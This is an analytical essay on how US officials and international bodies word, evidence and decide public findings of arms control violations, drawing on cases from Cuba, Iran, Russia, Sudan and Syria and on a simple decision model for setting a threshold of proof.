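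In intelligence writing, "assesses" marks a statement as a judgement rather than a known fact, and does not indicate how likely the statement is to be true. Readers used to ordinary English may take it as a slightly official way of saying "knows". The department uses the verb to say both that Iran did not make a nuclear weapon in 2024 and that Russia has a biological weapons programme.

Nuclear testing shows how a qualifier can disappear from one document to the next. In May 2019 Lieutenant General Robert Ashley, director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said that Russia was "probably" not observing its testing moratorium in a way consistent with a standard of zero nuclear yield. Just Security's *Cooking the WMD Books* points out that the April 2019 compliance report had not mentioned testing, and that the international body that monitors for nuclear explosions said it had detected nothing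 unusual. The 2025 edition of the compliance report omits "probably" and records that earlier reports "assessed that Russia has conducted supercritical nuclear weapons tests", meaning tests with a self-sustaining chain reaction. New intelligence after 2019 may have justified the firmer wording, but readers of the public text cannot tell whether the evidence improved or only the wording changed.

### How readers understand probability words

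Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates office in the 1950s and 1960s, worked on a 1951 estimate that called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". A senior State Department official asked Kent what odds he had meant, and Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed the text with him what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. In his essay "Words of Estimative Probability" (1964), he proposed fixed meanings for such terms, with "probable" at about 75 per cent, give or take 12. He did not discuss confidence levels, as the National Intelligence University notes, and for decades the agencies used "confidence" loosely.

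Specialists can share a vocabulary reasonably well. A survey in the 1960s asked analysts and policy officials what odds they attached to common expressions. For "probably", the most frequent answer was 75 per cent among analysts and 70 per cent among policy officials, and most answers were close to those figures. The gap was slightly wider for "undoubtedly", at 100 and 90 per cent. But these respondents read estimates as part of their jobs, and the compliance report must also be clear to journalists and foreign governments.

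Much of the later evidence comes from climate science, because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) also gives its probability words fixed meanings. David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por (2009) gave 223 people sentences from an IPCC report. Readers took "very likely", which the IPCC defines as more than 90 per cent, to mean a considerably lower probability than intended, and "very unlikely" to mean a considerably higher one. Having the official table available did not correct this, but printing the numerical range beside the word brought readers closer to the intended meaning. Budescu and colleagues (2014) repeated the comparison with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages, and words with numbers again conveyed the intended meaning better than words alone.

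Bonnie Wintle and colleagues (2019) tested the directive's scale in an online experiment with 924 participants. One group saw only the words, and another saw the range in brackets after each term, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)". A third group could click through to the full table, and a fourth could see the numbers by holding the mouse over the word. On average, 32 per cent of interpretations matched the directive when participants saw the words alone, compared with 66 per cent when they saw the ranges in brackets. The click-through table and the pop-up did not substantially help.

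The bracket result is less impressive than it looks, because participants could copy the number in front of them and a third of interpretations were still wrong. The table's failure may be more useful for the compliance report. A scale in the report's introduction would be easy to add and would give outsiders a standard to hold the drafters to, but most readers of a country entry would probably never consult it.

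Stating probabilities as numbers does not solve the problem of conveying confidence. Daniel Irwin and David Mandel (2023) ran two experiments, with 481 and 624 participants, including 41 intelligence analysts in the first. Most participants found numerical probabilities more informative than words, although the analysts were about evenly split on which they preferred. Both analysts and lay people tended to confuse probability with confidence. A reader told that a breach is "likely" and, in a separate sentence, that confidence is low may therefore conclude that the breach is less likely, when low confidence was meant to convey that the estimate could move either way.

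None of these studies tested how foreign ministries read an accusation against their own government or an ally. Such readers have a motive to choose the meaning that suits them, and a printed numerical range would at least narrow the choice.

### Cuba, 2002–2005

The best-documented quarrel over wording concerned Cuba. In February 2002 the staff of John Bolton, then under secretary of state for arms control, sought clearance for a speech with a passage on Cuban biological weapons. Christian Westermann, the biological weapons analyst in the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR), sent the text to other agencies with alternative wording and a note that INR did not agree with the original. Bolton summoned and rebuked him, and later tried to have him reassigned. At Bolton's Senate confirmation hearings in 2005, INR's former head, Carl Ford (not Christopher Ford), described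 this as bullying an analyst for doing his job. Bolton replied that Westermann had gone behind his back and lost his trust.

In May 2002 Bolton said that the United States believed Cuba had "at least a limited offensive biological warfare research and development effort". This cleared wording was weaker than what his staff had first proposed. Carl Ford had used nearly the same sentence in Senate testimony in March, so the analysts and the policy side agreed on the cleared text. Ford told senators in June that "effort" was deliberate, because "program" would suggest something more substantial than the evidence showed. Most people outside the clearance process would probably have missed that distinction and noticed only that the United States had accused Cuba of working on biological weapons.

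The agencies then changed their minds, judging in a 2004 estimate that it was unclear whether Cuba had an offensive effort or had ever had one. The 2005 compliance report set out this new view alongside policy officials' continuing belief in the earlier one. This was untidy but more useful to Congress than a compromise phrase, because it showed, as the grade "compliance concern" alone does not, that the facts themselves were in dispute inside the government.

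### Iran, 2019

The 2019 dispute over the State Department's arms control compliance report was about what to leave out. The department posted an unclassified version on 16 April, took it down, and restored it the next day without explanation. *Dispute Flares Among U.S. Officials Over Iran Arms Control Report* (Landay and Mohammed, 2019) cites five unnamed sources who said that intelligence agencies and some State Department officials thought the report politicized the assessment of Iran.

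The document was at most about a third as long as the previous year's. A five-paragraph section on "country concerns" replaced the detailed assessments of compliance with the NPT. In that section, the department wrote that Iran's retention of an archive of old nuclear documents, which Israel had disclosed in 2018, raised questions about whether Iran might plan to resume a weapons programme. The department added that any effort to do so would violate the NPT, as would keeping undeclared nuclear material, but it gave no evidence that Iran had done either. It also left out the judgements of US intelligence agencies and the IAEA that Iran had ended its weapons programme in 2003 and was keeping to the 2015 nuclear deal.

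That section could have been misleading even if every sentence in it about Iran was true. An intelligence product with the same omissions would have breached Directive 203, which requires analysts to acknowledge significant contrary information and explain how a judgement differs from earlier ones. The compliance report is not subject to those rules. The law does require the intelligence director's "concurrence" in the report, as the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Schiff, Engel, and Smith Demand Briefing and Documents* (2019) pointed out, but agreeing that the sentences are accurate does little to prevent a misleading selection of them.

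It is less clear whether the omissions were political. The department told Reuters that its judgement rested on a "careful assessment of all relevant information", and said it had published a short version to meet the 15 April deadline while officials reviewed what else they could declassify. Three of the sources attributed the result to a disagreement between Yleem Poblete, whose bureau drafted the report, and her superior, Andrea Thompson. Two said Poblete had wanted to include news stories and opinion pieces. A former official described a "food fight" over an inadequate draft that had classified information in its unclassified version. These accounts suggest disorder at least as much as a deliberate plan. Just Security's critic, a former official in the same bureau, thought the purpose was to build a case for war, but also complained of grammatical errors and of missing sections on Russia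 that would have been easy to copy from existing reports.

Three Democratic committee chairmen demanded a briefing and documents by 23 May. The department missed the deadline, a congressional aide told Reuters (2019). The full report appeared on 22 August, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns*, and drew the opposite complaint. In *Sources say Pompeo Aides 'Softened' Iran Report Despite Signals Intelligence*, Rosen (2019) cites American officials who said that an earlier draft had described intercepted communications about Iranian attempts to buy items associated with nuclear weapons and nuclear submarines, while the published text mentioned only "concerns". Someone may have softened the passage for political reasons, or officials may have removed the intercepts to protect the source, as they routinely do in unclassified documents. Only the classified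 version could show which explanation is right.

### Should the verifiers be independent?

Both disputes were about who should decide the final wording of a sentence. One option is a separate verification bureau that has its own access to intelligence and does not negotiate treaties. The State Department had such a bureau in the early 2000s, and the department's inspectors examined how it worked.

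Congress had insisted on the arrangement to keep compliance judgements away from negotiators. The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Bureau of Verification and Compliance* (2004) found that the arrangement had largely worked as Congress intended. The bureau had an independent voice, compliance assessments were more rigorous, and other officials now accepted that verification belonged in any negotiation. Staff appreciated leaders who defended their views in arguments with other agencies, though several questioned how much dissent the assistant secretary would tolerate within the bureau.

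The inspectors objected mostly to what the bureau did with its independence. It had 82 full-time positions, 20 of them vacant, and wanted to grow to 109. It claimed a seat in more than 30 interagency groups. Its main task, the annual compliance report, was "woefully behind schedule". The latest edition, covering 2000 and 2001, had reached Congress only in June 2003. The assistant secretary, Paula DeSutter, argued that a better report was worth the delay, and planned to include more highly classified material. Some of her staff thought she could have kept the lower classification and briefed members of Congress on the rest.

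The most serious point was the bureau's own intelligence analysis. Its leaders thought that INR and the CIA's arms control staff gave them too little support, so they set up secure rooms, took direct feeds of raw intelligence and had staff write their own assessments, some of which reached senior officials elsewhere in the department. INR did have too few people for the work. But several of the bureau's staff told the inspectors that they had no training as intelligence analysts and were uncomfortable acting as analysts, and other offices questioned the quality and accuracy of the results. When one bureau selects the raw reports, judges the facts and then applies the treaty, it removes the check that separate analysts provide. The inspectors wanted a group of trained analysts inside INR to do the work instead.

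The inspectors also noticed that the bureau was losing the kind of independence it had been created to protect. Its staff were in Libya arranging the removal of the country's weapons programmes, and would next report on whether Libya had kept its commitments and whether the verification had been good enough. The inspectors wrote that everyone would have called it unacceptable if the arms control bureau had done both.

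Separation caused problems outside the bureau too. A companion inspection, the State Department Office of Inspector General's *The Bureau of Arms Control* (2004), described three bureaus fighting over jurisdiction, sending competing memos to the department's leaders and arriving at interagency meetings with conflicting positions. At a 2004 meeting on the NPT, an under secretary, three assistant secretaries and an ambassador all spoke for the United States, and foreign delegations had to work out whose position counted. The inspectors thought this confusion invited politicization, which complicates the argument that a separate bureau prevents it.

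They proposed merging the arms control and nonproliferation bureaus but keeping verification separate, in a small unit whose Senate-confirmed head would report directly to the Secretary of State. The unit would have no operations to run and no large staff to manage. On their evidence, this was a better design than either a full bureau or none, because an assistant secretary has the same rank as the officials whose agreements she is judging, while a unit in the Secretary's office can bypass those officials and go directly to the Secretary.

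The department took only part of the advice. Secretary of State Colin Powell approved the merger of the other two bureaus in January 2005, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center. Verification remained a bureau, and by 2010 its name also included "Implementation." The State Department Office of Inspector General's later *Inspection of the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification, and Compliance* recommended formal guidance for the people who draft and edit the compliance report, and the office lists that recommendation as implemented.

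The 2025 reorganization moved further from the 2004 design by putting the compliance bureau into the merged organization instead of keeping it outside. *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (Flatoff, Liang and Clarke, 2026) reports that Christopher Yeaw, the head of the merged bureau, briefly led the American delegation at the 2026 NPT review conference. Unless the department has moved the compliance drafters elsewhere, he is in charge of both the diplomacy and the findings, which is the combination that Congress created a separate bureau to prevent. An official in that position may still judge other countries' compliance fairly.

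## How sure officials must be before they accuse in public

No published rule sets how strong the evidence must be before American officials find a violation. The law requiring the compliance report, in Title 22 of the U.S. Code, leaves them to decide when an open question has become a violation. The State Department defines a violation only by reference to what the government determines. The department's inspectors once recommended formal guidance for the report's drafters, but if that guidance includes a standard of proof, the department does not appear to have published it.

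The former American negotiator Edward Ifft explains in *Witness for the Prosecution* that inspectors under bilateral treaties may report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation", because a judgement may need information from other sources. The officials who turn an ambiguity into a finding have no comparable rule. Some related laws set thresholds for other steps, but not for the finding itself. For example, the Treasury Secretary must name people who contributed to a breach when there is "credible information" that they did so.

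Officials have also disagreed about when to mention a case. Paula DeSutter, who ran the verification bureau under George W. Bush, told the House Armed Services Committee's hearing *INF Withdrawal and the Future of Arms Control* (2019) that she suspected the Obama administration had read the law as covering only clear violations, or only issues it had already raised with the other country. She preferred Reagan's practice of reporting possible, probable and certain violations to Congress and the public, although his unclassified reports also left out issues not yet raised with Moscow.

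### The sanctions law on chemical and biological weapons

A 1991 law on chemical and biological weapons comes closest to stating a threshold. Section 5604 of the U.S. Code applies when "persuasive information" indicates a "substantial possibility" that a foreign government has used such weapons or made substantial preparation to use them. The President must then determine within 60 days whether that government has used them in violation of international law, or has used lethal ones against its own people. Since 1993 the Secretary of State has exercised most of this authority.

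A "substantial possibility" starts the 60-day period for a decision, but it is not the standard of proof for that decision. A 20 per cent chance that an army had used nerve gas might well be a substantial possibility. The Secretary would then have to decide whether the army had used it, but that chance would not justify deciding that it had. Evidence of preparation can also start the 60 days, but sanctions require a determination of actual use.

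For the determination itself, the law lists what the President must consider:

- all physical and circumstantial evidence;
- information from alleged victims, witnesses and independent observers;
- how far the accused government had access to the weapon;
- official and unofficial statements about the possible use;
- whether the government will admit UN or other legitimate investigators promptly.

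The law does not rank these five matters or set how strong they must be together. It also does not require the President to publish evidence. He must report the determination and the sanctions to Congress, and the chair of either foreign affairs committee can demand a written analysis of all five within 60 days.

A determination requires the President to immediately cut off most foreign aid, arms sales, government credit and exports of sensitive technology. A second round of sanctions follows unless he certifies within three months that the accused government has stopped using the weapons, has given reliable assurances for the future and will accept inspections or other reliable checks. He can waive sanctions if he considers a waiver essential to national security. The United States used the law against Syria in 2013 and against North Korea in February 2018, after Kim Jong Un's half-brother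 was killed with a nerve agent in Malaysia.

### Russia, 2018 and 2021

On 4 March 2018 a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer living in England, and his daughter Yulia. British authorities identified it as a Novichok, one of a group of agents the Soviet Union developed. In April the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, confirmed the identification but did not establish who had used the agent. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia, the Skripal Poisoning, and U.S. Sanctions* (2019), on 12 April the Trump administration held Russia responsible, either for using the agent deliberately or for failing to declare and secure its stocks.

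Russia would have breached the convention either by using the nerve agent or by losing control of it, but only deliberate use could bring sanctions under the 1991 law. On 6 August 2018, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo determined that the Russian government had used the agent. His spokesperson announced this in what MPR News' *U.S. to impose new sanctions on Russia for nerve agent attacks* (2018) called a brief statement, without explaining how officials had ruled out a loss of control. The Russian embassy complained that it had yet to hear any facts or evidence, according to The Mining Journal's *US imposing new Russia sanctions over chemical attack in Britain* (2018). The most detailed public evidence came from Britain, which in September charged two men whom Prime Minister Theresa May identified as Russian military intelligence officers.

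The 60-day limit did little to speed up the decision. By 12 April the administration evidently saw at least a substantial possibility of deliberate use, but Pompeo took another 116 days to decide, and MPR News attributed the eventual sanctions to pressure from Congress. The full 2019 edition of the compliance report still made no finding against Russia over the Skripal attack, although the 2020 edition did, according to CSIS's *Decoding the Latest U.S. Report on Arms Control* (2020).

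The case of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny shows how much a finding depends on an administration's willingness to make one. Navalny fell ill on a flight in Siberia on 20 August 2020. German officials said they had unequivocal evidence of a Novichok nerve agent, and the OPCW also found one. *U.S. Sanctions Russia for Chemical Weapons Use* (Masterson, 2021) reports that the Trump administration chose not to invoke the US chemical weapons sanctions law. The Biden administration invoked it on 2 March 2021, within six weeks of taking office. New intelligence may have arrived in between, but the laboratory evidence had been available for months.

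This time officials indicated how good their evidence was. Good Morning America (2021) reported that one official told reporters the intelligence agencies had "high confidence" that officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, had used the agent. In August, the Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Operatives and Entities* (2021) named eight people as participants. Officials described how members of the group had watched Navalny, broken into his hotel room, put the agent on his belongings and tried to erase the evidence. They used "reportedly" for several of the roles, so they seem to have drawn partly on published investigations. That would have let them release details without exposing American sources.

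Russia's conduct on access, one of the factors in the law, also counted against it. In October 2020 it asked the OPCW for technical help, but in December it told the organisation that a mission "no longer seemed relevant".

### Sudan, 2025

The United States published far less about Sudan, whose army has been fighting the Rapid Support Forces in a civil war. On 24 April 2025 a senior State Department official determined that the Sudanese government had used chemical weapons. When the department told Congress on 22 May, it added a finding that Sudan was not complying with the Chemical Weapons Convention (Scoop, *Imposing Measures On Sudan For Its Use Of Chemical Weapons*, 2025). The legal notice that followed, the State Department's *Determinations Regarding Use of Chemical Weapons by Sudan* (2025), lists the sanctions and waivers but does not identify a chemical, a place or a victim.

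Later that year, in the United States' *Statement at the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, American diplomats told the OPCW's members that the determination had followed "rigorous analysis" and pointed to recent media reports about chlorine. By July 2026 Washington had still not disclosed where or when the attacks took place, according to allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026). Baker McKenzie's *Additional Sanctions on Sudan* (2026) dates the decision to impose a second round of sanctions to 23 June 2026, about eleven months after the law's three-month limit ran out.

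Sudan denies the charge. Its representative told the UN Security Council that neither its embassy in Washington nor the OPCW had received any proof, and he recalled earlier American weapons claims that had turned out to be unfounded (allAfrica, *Sudan Again Rejects U.S. Chemical Weapons Allegations*, 2026). A Sudanese government committee reported no evidence of chemical weapons "in the locations examined". This is weak support for Sudan because the committee was investigating its own government and may have looked in the wrong places, since the United States had not said which places it meant.

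The United States and Sudan each accuse the other of avoiding an investigation. Flatoff (2026), in *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use*, quotes the American ambassador demanding "unhindered, transparent access" for the OPCW and the Sudanese foreign ministry complaining that Washington ignored its invitations to send experts. In late July, Sudan said it was ready to cooperate with the OPCW, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sudan Opens Door to Int'l Probe into Chemical Weapons Allegations* (2026).

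Outsiders have since found evidence that supports the charge. A France 24 investigation found strong signs that the army had used chlorine as a weapon in 2024. Euronews' *Investigation alleges chemical weapons use in Sudan* (2026) reports that former OPCW officials said in September 2026 that they had evidence the government may have used chemicals. Harding (2026), in *Former investigators have 'every reason to believe' chemical weapons were used*, reports that former investigators called the circumstantial case over an attack at the al-Jaili refinery "very strong". None of this shows what American officials knew in April 2025, or whether al-Jaili was the attack they meant.

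The United States published little of its own evidence when it made these three determinations. The lack of evidence mattered less in the Skripal and Navalny cases, because a European government and the OPCW had already confirmed that someone had used a nerve agent. In the Sudan case, readers in 2025 had almost no basis for believing the finding except trust in the State Department.

### Deriving a threshold

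Without a rule, the right threshold depends on what mistakes would cost. Let *p* be the probability, as officials judge it, that a state has broken an agreement. A false charge costs *F*, silence about a real breach costs *M*, and a correct decision costs nothing. The expected cost of accusing is (1 − *p*) × *F*, because the charge does harm only if the state is innocent. The expected cost of silence is *p* × *M*. Accusing is the better choice when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to:

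*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a false charge is three times as bad as a missed breach, *F* is 3, *M* is 1 and the threshold is 75 per cent. The threshold is 50 per cent if the two mistakes are equally bad and 90 per cent if a false charge is nine times as bad.

How sure officials must be before they accuse a state in public should depend on the breach. Ifft distinguishes technical lapses, such as late data, from violations that could change a military balance. Staying silent about a violation of the second kind does more harm, which is a reason to accuse on weaker evidence. But a false charge of a grave breach can also do more harm, since it may lead to sanctions or war, so the ratio of harm from silence to harm from a false charge may not change much.

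Officials can also take a middle option in the compliance report and state a compliance concern. Suppose stating a concern causes a loss of 0.5 if the state is innocent, because it somewhat damages relations, and 0.4 if the state is guilty, because it is a weaker response than a charge. Its expected loss is 0.5 × (1 − *p*) + 0.4 × *p*, or 0.5 − 0.1*p*. With *F* at 3 and *M* at 1, the three options compare as follows.

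| Probability of a breach | Silence | Concern | Violation finding | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.47 | 2.10 | Silence |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.44 | 1.20 | Concern |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.60 | Concern |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.30 | Violation finding |

Silence and a concern have the same expected loss when *p* = 0.5 − 0.1*p*, which gives a *p* of about 45 per cent. A concern and a violation finding have the same expected loss when 0.5 − 0.1*p* = 3 × (1 − *p*), which gives about 86 per cent. Adding the middle grade raises the threshold for a violation finding from 75 to 86 per cent. Officials who are 80 per cent sure would do better to accuse than to stay silent, but better still to state a concern.

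How far the bar rises depends on how useful a concern is. If raising a concern did little about a guilty state, and so cost 0.8 rather than 0.4, it would be the best option only when officials were between about 71 and 76 per cent sure of guilt. If instead the press treated every concern as an accusation, raising the cost to an innocent state to 1.5, the range would also be narrow, from about 71 to 79 per cent. Nobody has measured these costs, and officials in different departments would probably estimate them differently.

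The model leaves out the other side's reactions. A state that knows Washington rarely accuses when it is less than 86 per cent sure can try to keep its conduct ambiguous enough to avoid a charge. A charge may also lead the state to correct a breach, hide the evidence better or leave the treaty, and each of these would change how much harm or good the charge does.

The model also treats each finding separately, although governments make many of them and readers remember the mistakes. If officials made 20 independent findings, each with a 90 per cent chance of being right, they should expect two to be false and would have only a 12 per cent chance of getting all 20 right. A false charge makes later true ones less credible, so it does harm beyond its own case. Repeated silence also does harm. DeSutter argued that when the United States ignores one deliberate breach, it weakens all its other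 limits.

Finally, officials can wait while they collect more intelligence or raise the matter privately, and the other state's reply may be evidence. DeSutter's test was whether the other side corrects its conduct, since a country that has made a mistake usually will. She recalled that Moscow had often changed a practice under the INF Treaty after American complaints, without admitting a violation. The danger of waiting is that the state may use the time to finish a weapon, as Russia did with its 9M729 cruise missile.

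### The 9M729 and the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, whether nuclear or conventional. It did not ban missiles of the same range on ships and aircraft, and a country could test those from a fixed launcher on the ground. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, criticize the treaty's provision for inspections, which continued for only ten years after a three-year period for destroying the missiles. After the inspections ended in 2001, the United States had to rely on its own intelligence.

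Russia probably began developing the 9M729 by the mid-2000s. American officials told the New York Times in January 2014 that flight tests had begun as early as 2008, and that by the end of 2011 they were concerned about Russia's compliance. They first raised the issue with Russia in May 2013. Russian officials replied that they had looked into the matter and considered it closed.

DeSutter told Congress she was "chagrined" at the failure to raise the issue between 2010 and 2013. If officials had no firm concern until late 2011, her criticism applies more to the last year and a half of that period than to the start. Officials may also have hesitated because a specific question would show Russia which tests the United States had detected. But the delay gave Russia more time to develop the missile before having to answer for it.

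The State Department made the charge public in its July 2014 compliance report, finding Russia "in violation of its obligations" not to possess, produce or flight-test a ground-launched cruise missile of the forbidden range, or to possess or produce its launchers. The public text omitted the missile's name and when and where Russia had tested it. That December Congress demanded briefings every six months and a fuller report on the breach. In 2017 it also ordered the Director of National Intelligence to notify it within 15 days of determining that Russia had developed, tested or deployed a system inconsistent with the treaty.

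The United States released details to the public slowly. In November 2017 an American official named the missile as the 9M729. A year later Daniel Coats, then Director of National Intelligence, said Russia had first flown the missile well beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher and then less than 500 km from a mobile one. The full compliance report of August 2019 added, as the Arms Control Association noted at the time, that Russia had completed its flight tests in 2015 and had several battalions in the field by the end of 2018.

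Coats's description suggests that the case was hard to prove because each flight test could look legal on its own. A long flight from a fixed launcher could be a legal test of a missile for ships or aircraft, and a short flight from a mobile launcher could be a legal test of a missile with a range below 500 km. The breach became clear only when analysts could show that Russia had flown the same missile in both ways. Officials have not fully explained in public why they moved from concern to accusation, but establishing this link was probably the main factual step.

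Two other developments probably contributed. By July 2014 more than a year of private talks had produced no satisfactory explanation, and the department later cited Russia's failure to explain the tests as part of the context for its finding. Russia had also annexed Crimea that March. Relations were already badly damaged, so a public charge could do less further harm. In the model, this lowers *F* and therefore the threshold. The public record does not show how much this mattered compared with the evidence.

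#### Allies and the Russian denial

On 4 December 2018 NATO's foreign ministers declared that Russia had developed and fielded the 9M729 missile in violation of the INF Treaty, and they supported the American finding of a material breach. Alexander Vershbow, a former deputy secretary general of NATO, testified that the allies had seen the evidence. Their agreement carries some weight, because European governments wanted to keep the treaty and had reason to look for weaknesses in the case against Russia. They may have supported the later American withdrawal for a different reason. The Federation of American Scientists argued that NATO had preferred to stay in the treaty and followed Washington to avoid an open split.

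Russia acknowledged the missile but denied that it could fly farther than permitted. In January 2019 the Russian military showed journalists and foreign officers a launch canister and launcher, and gave the missile's maximum range as 480 km. Officers said its range was slightly shorter than that of an older, permitted missile because it carried a heavier warhead. American officials stayed away, arguing that a stationary display could not establish range. They were right, since range depends on fuel, engine and weight, which visitors could not check by looking at a canister. But the United States had not published its flight data, so outsiders could not test the two accounts against each other.

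Russia also accused the United States of breaching the treaty, partly because it suspected that American missile defence sites in Romania and Poland could launch offensive missiles. Vershbow thought little of the countercharge but suggested letting Russia inspect the sites as part of a new arrangement.

President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty. The United States suspended its obligations the following February, Russia did the same, and the US withdrawal took effect on 2 August 2019. Coats's account of the tests and NATO's declaration came after Trump's announcement. The timing suggests officials released more when they needed support for withdrawal, though they may also have judged by then that the information was less sensitive.

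The three witnesses at the 2019 hearing agreed that Russia had breached the treaty, though they disagreed about whether to leave it. Former senator Richard Lugar opposed withdrawal but still thought Russia was guilty. Their agreement makes it less likely that the charge was only a pretext for withdrawing.

### Secret evidence

Governments often withhold evidence because releasing it would reveal how they obtained it. A picture can show how sharp a satellite's cameras are, and quoting a phone call alerts the speaker that someone was listening. Ifft concludes that governments cannot and should not share everything with international bodies. In exceptional cases, they release such evidence anyway. In 1962 the United States showed the UN photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba, and in 1983 it released intercepted Soviet communications about the shooting down of a Korean airliner.

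The simple model also leaves out the harm done by disclosing evidence. Suppose that a convincing violation finding requires disclosures that add 0.2 to the harm, whether or not the state is guilty. The threshold for a finding rises from 86 to 93 per cent. If the disclosures add more than 0.4, officials should never make the finding, even if they are certain, because stating a concern would always do less harm. Officials can avoid this harm by accusing a state without disclosing evidence, as they did with Sudan, but fewer people will believe the charge.

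The Federation of American Scientists made this complaint about the 2020 compliance report, mainly over nuclear testing. The department had assessed that Russia had conducted experiments with a nuclear yield, but wrote that it did not know how many supercritical tests, "if any", Russia had carried out in 2019. Those statements are compatible, because the assessment could rest on earlier years. But the public text identified no specific test and referred readers to a classified annex. The federation objected similarly to the report's treatment of China. Russia and China both rejected the allegations, and the lack of public evidence made this easier.

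By contrast, the federation thought Russia had probably breached the INF Treaty, even though the federation opposed the American withdrawal. By then, officials had named the missile and described its tests. That disclosure gave outside experts a specific claim to assess, though it may not be the only reason for the difference.

The department does not appear to have answered the federation directly. Its general answer is the annex, which is reasonable for Congress, because members with access can question the evidence. But a charge is partly meant to persuade foreign governments and the public, who cannot read the annex.

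Governments have some options between silence and full publication. They can show evidence privately to allies, as the United States did over the 9M729, although other states must still decide whether to trust the allies who saw it. Ifft proposes that governments use secret information to direct international inspectors to suspicious sites without revealing its origin. Inspectors would have less reason to trust an unexplained tip, but over time they would learn which governments gave good ones. His caution comes partly from the US failure to give UN inspectors the incriminating information it had promised before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, either because it held some back or because it had none. Since then, he writes, most of the world has trusted respected international bodies more than any single country.

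### What follows detection

In 1961 Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, published "After Detection—What?" in Foreign Affairs. He argued that the ability to detect a breach does not deter a state unless that state also expects a damaging response. A government that found a breach would have to persuade its own public and its allies to accept the risks and expense of responding. A violator could count on their reluctance, especially if the evidence was ambiguous.

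His argument affects the threshold because, in the model, a correct charge removes all the harm of silence. If the accuser has no good response, the charge may remove only half. When the only options are accusing and staying silent, the threshold then becomes *F* / (*F* + 0.5*M*), and with the same numbers it rises from 75 to 86 per cent. Officials who expect an accusation to achieve little therefore have a reason to demand stronger proof or stay silent.

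Koch and colleagues found support for Iklé's argument in the Siberian radar at Krasnoyarsk, which Reagan had complained about in 1984. The United States was likely to see the radar, but Soviet leaders built it anyway because they expected a response they could accept. The 9M729 missile also fits the argument, since Russia completed its flight tests the year after the public charge and then deployed it.

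The witnesses at the 2019 hearing drew different lessons from this. DeSutter thought years of diplomacy had failed and the United States could not keep complying with the treaty alone, but she did not consider withdrawal a sufficient response. Lugar thought it easier to expose and reverse violations inside the treaty than outside it. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that withdrawal, which the department had called a remedy for the breach, legally freed Russia to deploy more of the missiles. It also freed the United States, which tested a ground-launched missile of the formerly banned range 16 days after the treaty ended.

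Koch and colleagues recommend that governments identify likely violations and choose their responses in advance, partly to deter cheating. They concede that a government may want to keep its preparations for a partner's cheating secret. Congress chose a response in advance in the 1991 sanctions law, which fixed the penalties before any particular breach. But automatic penalties make a false determination more harmful, and officials can avoid imposing them by not making a determination, as the Trump administration did after the attack on Navalny.

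## Standards used by other governments and international bodies

The compliance report records one government's opinion, and few other governments could produce a similar report. Ifft asks how a country such as Bolivia is supposed to judge technical claims about Iran for itself. Many smaller states rely on the international bodies that run the agreements. These bodies usually separate fact-finding from accusation more strictly than the United States does, and they rarely use the word "violation".

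### How IAEA inspectors express doubt

The IAEA's inspectors and analysts belong to its secretariat, the permanent staff under the Director General. They report technical conclusions to the Board of Governors, and only the Board can find a state in non-compliance.

The secretariat's best-known judgement of likelihood concerns al-Kibar, the Syrian site that Israel bombed in 2007. In the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), it concluded that the destroyed building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. Syria had cleared away the debris and had let inspectors visit only once, so they worked with what was left:

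- The building's dimensions on satellite images were comparable to those of a North Korean reactor at Yongbyon.
- Images taken just after the bombing showed a large central hall, shielding and what looked like a pond for spent fuel.
- The river pumps could have cooled a 25-megawatt reactor, and no pipe ran from them to the water treatment plant that Syria said they supplied.
- Soil samples contained particles of processed uranium. Syria blamed Israeli missiles, an explanation to which the secretariat gave "a low probability".

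The inspectors also reported inconclusive evidence. The graphite particles were too small to show whether the graphite was pure enough for a reactor, and the stainless steel could have had other uses. They gave no assessment of three related sites. In a footnote, the secretariat explained that absolute proof of compliance or non-compliance is impossible and that it must draw "reasonable" inferences from all the available information. It gave no percentage for "very likely". American analysts use the term to mean 80 to 95 per cent, but their scale does not bind the IAEA.

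The standard for closing a case can be much lower. Inspectors had also found unexplained uranium at a small Syrian research reactor, and Syria had changed its explanation of where it came from. After taking samples at a plant in Homs, they judged Syria's latest account "not inconsistent" with their findings and moved the matter to routine inspection without requiring Syria to prove the account.

The other common phrase, that the agency cannot provide assurance, means that inspectors have failed to verify something, not that they think a weapons programme is likely. In his June 2026 report on Iran, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), the IAEA Director General wrote that the agency would "not be in a position to provide assurance" of a purely peaceful programme until Iran helped resolve the open questions.

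One reason the IAEA could not provide assurance was that Iran had not explained undeclared nuclear material, which is suspicious in itself. Another was that Iran had stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. Without the protocol, inspectors can say little about undeclared activity in any country, even an innocent one. Readers told only that the IAEA "cannot provide assurance" therefore need to know why before drawing a conclusion about the state's conduct.

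### From a technical report to a vote

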